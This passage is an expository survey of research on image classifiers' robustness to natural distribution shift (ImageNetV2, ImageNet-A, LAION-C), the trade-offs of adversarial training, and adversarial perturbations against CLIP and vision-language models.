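The generalization gap comes from random variation in which images were sampled. With 10,000 images it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, so it cannot explain the drop. The adaptivity gap comes from overfitting to the test set. Researchers keep the designs that score well on the validation images, and some of those designs may suit only those images. The distribution gap comes from a systematic difference between the old and new photographs.

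A single classifier cannot show which of the last two is responsible, but a large group of classifiers can. Across the whole group, the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.11 points on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19), and the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. Later classifiers came out of more rounds of tuning on the same validation images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they would have lost part of their lead on the new images, and the slope of the line would have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

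They also built two easier test sets from the same Flickr candidates. All three sets contain correctly labelled images, and they differ only in how often workers had selected them:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

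The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

### Why the accuracies fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise, but they did not claim that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. Difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

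To get the accuracy $\alpha_j$ on the whole set, note that $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $s_j-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau\leq s_j$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so

$$\alpha_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha_j)=\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The second form, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, is accuracy on the probit scale. Two test sets with parameters $(\mu_1,\sigma_1)$ and $(\mu_2,\sigma_2)$ give two such equations for the same skill. Eliminating $s_j$ leaves a straight line:

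$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2})=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1})+\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale, so the slope is 1. A shift of 0.35 fits the published figures well. It predicts an accuracy of 72.6% for the best classifier (72.2% measured), 66.7% for ResNet-152 (67.0% measured) and 42.6% for AlexNet (44.0% measured).

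This calculation also weakens Recht and colleagues' reading of the 1.11 slope, which was that robustness improves with accuracy because better classifiers lose fewer points. A uniform increase in difficulty produces nearly the same slope on the percentage scale, since a given probit shift lowers accuracy by fewer points at 83% than at 57%. The best classifiers handled the shift no better than AlexNet did, and not much worse. With AlexNet's probit shift, the best one would have scored 73.7%, 1.5 points above its real score. That small gap leaves little room for extra overfitting in the later models.

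The same study included a first test of whether adversarial training helps. Recht and colleagues had also replicated the CIFAR-10 test set, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and the fitted slope was 1.69. A network adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes fell almost exactly on the same line as the other models, so it did about as well on the new images as an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, and with a slope of 1.69, each point lost on the original test set corresponds to a loss of 1.69 points on the new images. This is only one network on a small-image dataset, but it is the result we would expect if natural shift is a separate problem.

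### A bias in the replication

Much of the drop on ImageNetV2 comes from noise in how its images were selected. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Matching on these estimates makes the new images systematically harder, even if the noise is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate.

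Suppose there are only two kinds of image: clear ones, which 90% of workers would select, and unclear ones, which 60% would select. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear, because they have already been filtered, but only 20% of the raw Flickr candidates are. Exactly eight out of ten workers would select a clear image with probability 0.19 and an unclear one with probability 0.12. Among the ImageNet images with this result, 86% are clear, and their true selection frequency averages 0.86. Among the Flickr candidates with the same result, only 29% are clear, and the average is 0.69. The two groups have the same observed selection frequency, but the Flickr images are much less recognisable on average.

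Engstrom and colleagues worked out the general effect for a simplified case. If the true frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution in ImageNet and a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution on Flickr, then matching with $n$ workers per image produces a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With 40 workers, that share would be 9%.

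Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The frequencies were probably higher overall because the workers were better screened. Engstrom and colleagues also reanalysed the original data to rule out the change of set-up as the cause. Repeating the matching with five workers instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the noise explanation predicts.

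The last step was to estimate how classifiers would do on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the new 40-worker estimates cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those estimates are still noisy, which leaves some bias. A standard statistical correction for that bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

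The analysis attributes 8.1 of the 11.7 points to selection frequency. About 31% of the drop remains, or between 2.1 and 5.1 points given the margin of error. Some of that may also be bias, because the model treats all workers as equally willing to select an image. The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Because the slope is no longer clearly above 1, it is weaker evidence against overfitting, but there is still no sign that the drop is larger for later classifiers.

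The correction explains most of the drop, but it doesn't make classifiers more robust. They still lose nearly 12 points on correctly labelled photographs, mainly because those photographs are somewhat less recognisable. People seem to be less affected. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. It is still unclear whether classifiers are also sensitive to subtler differences between two collections of equally recognisable images.

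### How ImageNet-A selects its photographs

ImageNetV2 is meant to resemble ImageNet. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (first posted in 2019, published in 2021), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues instead looked for photographs that are as hard as possible for classifiers to label. They chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. Then they filtered a large supply of labelled photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

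The dragonfly class shows how severe the filter was. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. Some mistakes were very common, so they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, which left 1,452. Finally, they picked 80 clear photographs by hand. The complete dataset has 7,500 images.

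The photographs in ImageNet-A are called "adversarial" because they were selected to be difficult. Their pixels are not perturbed, so there is no distance limit, and every classifier sees the same photographs. A low score on ImageNet-A does not show how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because the ResNet-50 filter removed photographs that were too easy, including 89% of those of dragonflies.

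The images are still recognisable to people. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%, based on their own graduate students, and ordinary classifiers reach at least 90% on the usual ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On ImageNet-A, the classifiers they tested did far worse:

| Network and training | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained from scratch | 2.17 |
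| Adversarially trained | 1.68 |
| ResNet-50, training images repainted in artistic styles | 2.30 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix (pieces of one image pasted into another) | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| Res2Net-50, with redesigned building blocks | 14.59 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

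The retrained ResNet-50 played no part in the filtering, so its 2.17% accuracy shows that the failures are not specific to two networks. Training on artistic styles greatly improves robustness to synthetic corruptions, but it added only 0.13 points here. This is some of the clearest evidence that a method can help with synthetic shift and do almost nothing for natural shift. Even training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the rest below 2%.

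The adversarially trained network's 1.68% is weaker evidence. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%, and both networks are so close to chance that a difference of half a point hardly matters. Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that better architectures are more promising than augmentation or extra data, but their filter biases the comparison towards that conclusion. It removed the images a ResNet-50 could recognise, which puts every variant of ResNet-50 at a disadvantage that a different architecture partly avoids.

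A companion dataset, ImageNet-O, tests whether a classifier assigns low confidence to objects outside its list of labels. It consists of 2,000 images from other categories that a ResNet-50 had confidently given an ImageNet label. ResNet-50's confidence separated them from ordinary images no better than chance.

### Small objects and distracting backgrounds

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, compared the photographs in ImageNet-A with ordinary ImageNet images. The objects in ImageNet-A were often smaller, and the backgrounds were more cluttered or unusual, such as a beach behind a stingray. The researchers also mapped which regions of 100 sampled images most influenced a network's answer. For about 70% of the mistakes, those regions did not overlap with the object.

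They then helped classifiers find the object. A ResNeXt-101's accuracy rose from 7.4% on enlarged images to 22.3% as part of an object detector, a system that locates objects before labelling them. For the stronger EfficientNet-B7, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the detectors learned from images with boxes drawn around the objects. But finding the object is clearly a large part of the difficulty, and neither pixel noise nor a small adversarial change tests whether a classifier can do that.

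Adversarial training did poorly, but one of their comparisons shows that adversarial examples can accompany better results on natural images, depending on how a network learns from them. AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to the clean training images, gave EfficientNet-B7 an accuracy of 44.7% without any detector, about 6.6 points above the ordinary version.

### The knee at ResNet-50

Filtering by one network creates a test whose difficulty depends on that network. Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against standard accuracy for many models and found a line that bends sharply at ResNet-50, the network used for the filtering. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among models with higher standard accuracy, each additional percentage point came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, compared with little more than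 one on ImageNetV2.

They concluded that adversarial filtration does not necessarily produce a harder shift, and pointed to a similar case in language processing. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, used questions filtered against existing models. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the new language model BERT scored 86%.

The knee shows that a near-zero score on ImageNet-A partly measures similarity to ResNet-50, so "2% accuracy" and "a drop of 12 points" cannot be compared as measures of the severity of two natural shifts. The failures are still real, since people recognise these photographs and many different networks did not.

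### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later results support the warning about ImageNet-A. Meta trained the family of models in *Perception Encoder* (2025) on 5.4 billion images with accompanying text. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one of the smaller versions beside their own model, and *DINOv3* reports results for models with a classifier trained on ImageNet. In the table, "zero-shot" means that the model matched images to class names without a classifier trained on ImageNet, and "linear probe" means that researchers trained one simple layer on ImageNet and left the rest of the model unchanged. All scores are accuracies in per cent.

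| Model | Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core G | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 92.6 | *Perception Encoder* |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 90.5 | *Perception Encoder* |
| PE-Core L | Zero-shot | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.2 | Huang and colleagues |
| IronViT-Softmax | Zero-shot | 83.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 | Huang and colleagues |
| PE-Core G | Linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 | *DINOv3* |
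| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | *DINOv3* |

The best models now match or exceed the human estimate of about 90% on ImageNet-A, so the benchmark is now of little use for testing the strongest systems. ImageNetV2 looked much easier in 2019, yet these models still lose five to eight points on it. Progress on ImageNet-A may also be somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues warned that huge web collections may come from the same sites as its photographs, in which case a model could have seen some test images during training.

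ImageNet-A can still separate models that score similarly on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. PE-Core L and IronViT-Softmax are within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet and about one point apart on ImageNetV2, but eight points apart on ImageNet-A. Standard accuracy alone no longer predicts the ImageNet-A score, so training data and training method must matter too.

The two results for PE-Core G support the same conclusion. Compared with the zero-shot version, training a classifier on ImageNet images raised accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet but only 1.4 points on ImageNetV2, and lowered it by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A. The uniform shift of 0.35 that fits the 2019 classifiers predicts an ImageNetV2 score of 81.4% for the ImageNet-trained version, close to the measured 81.6%. For the zero-shot version, it predicts 75.9%, more than four points below the measured score.

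## Whether robustness transfers: adversarial training, trade-offs and training data

More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, so a higher score on a shifted test set does not show that a method has made a network more robust. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones, and they separated the effect of robustness from that of accuracy.

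### Effective and relative robustness

Write $\mathrm{acc}_1$ for a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ for its accuracy on a shifted one. Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

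$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A method can raise $\rho$ and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both test sets. Relative robustness therefore compares the treated model $f'$ with the original model $f$ on the shifted images:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose an ordinary network is 76% accurate on ImageNet. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2. Suppose a robustness method then changes the two accuracies to 70% and 60%. The line predicts only 57.5% for a network with 70% standard accuracy, so the effective robustness is +2.5 points. But the relative robustness is −4.2 points, so the original network is the better choice for anyone who only wants correct labels on the new photographs.

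### From synthetic to natural shift

Several methods gave networks substantial effective robustness to corruptions or adversarial attacks, but neither kind was a good predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlations were 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, and even the larger one accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. Results on the other natural shifts were similar. Accuracy under brightness changes or Gaussian blur was a somewhat better predictor than most, but training on those two corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness on new datasets.

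The correlations may be low partly because there was little natural robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the largest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues highlight is 2.1 points, not much more than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the methods available in 2020 barely helped on ImageNetV2 than that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated in principle.

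Adversarial training did improve effective robustness on the two video tests, by an average of 6.7 points on one and 4.9 on the other. In these tests, a classifier labels one frame and is then scored on whichever nearby frame it handles worst, though people can hardly tell the frames apart. The improvement makes sense because the tests, like adversarial attacks, use the worst case among small changes. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled more of the worst frames correctly.

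ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. On this dataset, one network that combined adversarial training with layers for removing noise gained on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

One possible reason is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, which a cartoon preserves, and less on texture, which it changes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* and found this preference for shape. But they also found that, for a given architecture, adversarial training lowered performance on most shifted datasets. They mainly compared raw accuracies, so some of that loss reflects lower accuracy in general.

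### How adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training might also directly damage robustness to natural shift. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that it can make networks rely more on spurious features. These features accompany a label in the training data without determining it, such as the water behind a duck, whereas core features belong to the duck itself. Some researchers had blamed adversarial examples on spurious features, which suggests that adversarial training should make networks rely on these features less.

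Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ by multiplying each feature in $X$ by a weight in $\theta$ and adding the results. Write $r$ for the difference between $Y$ and the model's prediction on unchanged features. An attacker who can change the features by any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon$ can move the prediction by up to $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ in either direction, so the worst squared error is

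$$\left(|r|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, and the attacker's norm determines how their size is measured. For an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight. For an $\ell_2$ attack it depends on the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack it depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

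Suppose that in the training data the spurious feature is an exact copy of the core feature, or the same feature multiplied by three. These three models then make identical predictions on clean training data, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can move their predictions by different amounts:

| Model | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 on the core feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
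| Weight ½ on each feature | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Weight ⅓ on a spurious feature three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Using both features helps against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between them. It does not help against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which can change every feature by the full amount. A spurious feature on a larger scale helps against all three attacks because the same change distorts it less. But when the background no longer matches the object, the first model still works and the other two make errors.

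Real correlations are imperfect, so adversarial training shrinks the weights but adds some error on clean data. The theory also assumes Gaussian data and completely separate core and spurious features. An object and its background are roughly separate in this way, but Moayeri and colleagues point out that features such as colour can be harder to separate.

### Tests with swapped backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, using five perturbation budgets for each of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. One test used ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The background gap, which is the difference in accuracy between backgrounds from the object's own class and random backgrounds, was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten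 $\ell_\infty$ models. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7%, and that of the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget by 18.9%.

Another test, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training images. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background did not match. The results of both tests fit the theory that $\ell_2$ training has the more consistent effect.

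The evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. This dataset shows household objects photographed in people's homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary ones did, but a roughly constant share on ImageNet-C. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, since noise and blur leave an object in its usual surroundings.

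But the share of accuracy that a network keeps on a new test set can depend on its standard accuracy. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet keeps 78% of its ImageNet accuracy and the best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested keeps 87%, although both lie close to the same line relating accuracy on the two test sets. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to as little as 54.5%, so the share it keeps on ObjectNet would probably fall somewhat even if it relied no more on backgrounds than before.

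In a further experiment, Moayeri and colleagues found that spurious features can protect against attacks. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most images from the other five green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

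### When perturbations help

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives conditions under which training on perturbed data makes a model more robust to distribution shifts. Its artificial data has two classes, a core feature that always matches the class, and a spurious feature that matches it with probability $\zeta$. Each feature's separability measures how easily a classifier can tell its two values apart.

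They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the training data once to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the result. They compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature matched the class only half the time. Perturbations limited by the $\ell_2$ norm gave no consistent benefit. Those limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm often helped when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. If the core feature was harder to learn, both kinds of perturbation could do harm under this strong correlation.

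A rough calculation, with one number per feature and equal noise in both, shows why. Suppose the core feature points towards the correct class with strength $\mu_1$. The spurious feature has strength $\mu_2$ but points towards the correct class only with probability $\zeta$, so its average signal is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtracts the same amount from both signals, which removes a larger share of the weaker one. If $\zeta$ is 0.7, the average spurious signal is $0.4\mu_2$, which is weaker than the core signal unless $\mu_2$ is more than 2.5 times $\mu_1$. If $\zeta$ is 0.95, this threshold falls to about 1.1 times $\mu_1$. An $\ell_2$ attacker instead concentrates on the features with the largest weights, which removes a larger share of the core feature's signal.

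The two papers therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Moayeri and colleagues also predict harm from $\ell_\infty$ training only when the spurious feature has the larger scale. The outcome depends on the attacker's norm, the relative strength of the two features, how reliably the spurious feature matches the label, and whether that match still holds in the new data.

These quantities are hard to measure in photographs, and Wang and colleagues tested their predictions only on synthetic data with two features. The earlier theory could not account for why some of Moayeri's wider $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had smaller background gaps than ordinary ones, and Wang and colleagues' result might explain it. But those networks also had lower standard accuracy, so they had less accuracy to lose.

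### More data and more varied data

In Taori's comparison, only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains were small, and a larger dataset alone did not guarantee them. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer of its classes. Accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, which suggests that adding more images of the same kind would not help.

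Much larger gains came from models that learn to match images with captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) called a model robust if it was at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Only three models met this standard on natural shifts, and all three had learned from captions. The larger version of CLIP kept 93.8% of its accuracy, while a vision transformer trained on 300 million images without captions kept 66.2%.

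On synthetic shifts, however, CLIP kept only 67.6% and the other transformer kept 70.9%, so robustness to natural shift did not bring robustness to synthetic shift either. Newer models have improved on both. *DINOv3* reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet, and the best ImageNet-C result in its comparison.

The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Despite the title, their attacks were visible changes such as geometric masks, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's renditions. Models with ten times as much training data failed about 3 percentage points less often, and part of that difference may be due to model size, since the models with more data also tended to be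 larger. A DINOv2 model trained on a carefully selected dataset had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as much data did almost as well.

### Familiar corruptions and LAION-C

Web-scale training makes ImageNet-C scores harder to interpret. Li and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, so a model may score well because it saw similar corruptions in training rather than because it can handle new ones.

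Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. "Mosaic" rebuilds an image from small pictures with similar colours, "vertical lines" redraws it as bent line segments, and "glitched" shifts parts of the image and its colour channels. The other three cover the image with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five intensities. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bird or boat, so that people can do it too.

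Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and completed 11,400 trials in total. The best models easily beat the best people on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, and roughly matched them on the other three distortions. People did better on the most intense vertical lines. This is evidence that the best models can handle unfamiliar distortions. The models and people often made mistakes on different images, so they do not seem to handle distortions in the same way.

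The distortions might have made some images impossible to classify. To check this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer that had learned from two billion web images and trained it further on images with exactly these distortions. Its accuracy (in per cent) rose sharply:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
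| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the images therefore still contained enough information to be classified. Familiarity with vertical lines raised accuracy on them by 42 points, while accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly. If web data has had a similar effect on ImageNet-C, some of the improvement on that benchmark reflects familiarity with its corruptions rather than robustness to unfamiliar ones.

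LAION-C was also difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that can discuss images, but both are now old. *VLM-RobustBench* tested eleven newer open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. On multiple-choice questions about images, mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. The worst distortions, such as resampling the image at a different resolution, lowered scores by up to 34 points. So even familiar types of corruption can cause large losses, and the size of the loss is not proportional to how bad the corruption looks to people.

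### Small perturbations and current models

Robustness to natural shift gives little protection against adversarial attacks. The larger CLIP model kept almost 94% of its accuracy in Feuer's natural-shift tests, but *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that the model's average accuracy on a group of general image datasets fell from 83.7% to 4.0% when PGD could change each colour value by at most 1/255.

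Adversarial training can prevent most of that loss, though it can also lower accuracy on clean images. After adversarial fine-tuning, meaning a further round of adversarial training, the same model scored 73.3% on clean images and 72.9% under the attack. But on datasets that require finer distinctions, its clean accuracy was 45.6%, against 84.2% for ordinary CLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the paper's natural tests.

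The protection may not extend to larger changes. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) tested four adversarial fine-tuning methods at a budget of 4/255. The models' average accuracy across 15 datasets not used for fine-tuning was between 2.3% and 8.7%.

Models that describe images and answer questions about them are also still vulnerable, including commercial ones. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested its attack on 24 such models, including ten frontier commercial ones. The attack makes changes that people can hardly see, and its average success rate was higher than that of earlier attacks. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. This example was selected, so it doesn't show how often current models fail.

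Classifiers designed to resist attacks do much better. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best, a vision transformer called Swin-L, was 79.7% accurate on clean images and 62.3% under a strong set of attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

Even these classifiers often label images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of the four classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier's label matched people's choices about half the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because each choice had to match exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers, which fixes the overall average at 50%.

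A fairer test covered 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to generate the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.
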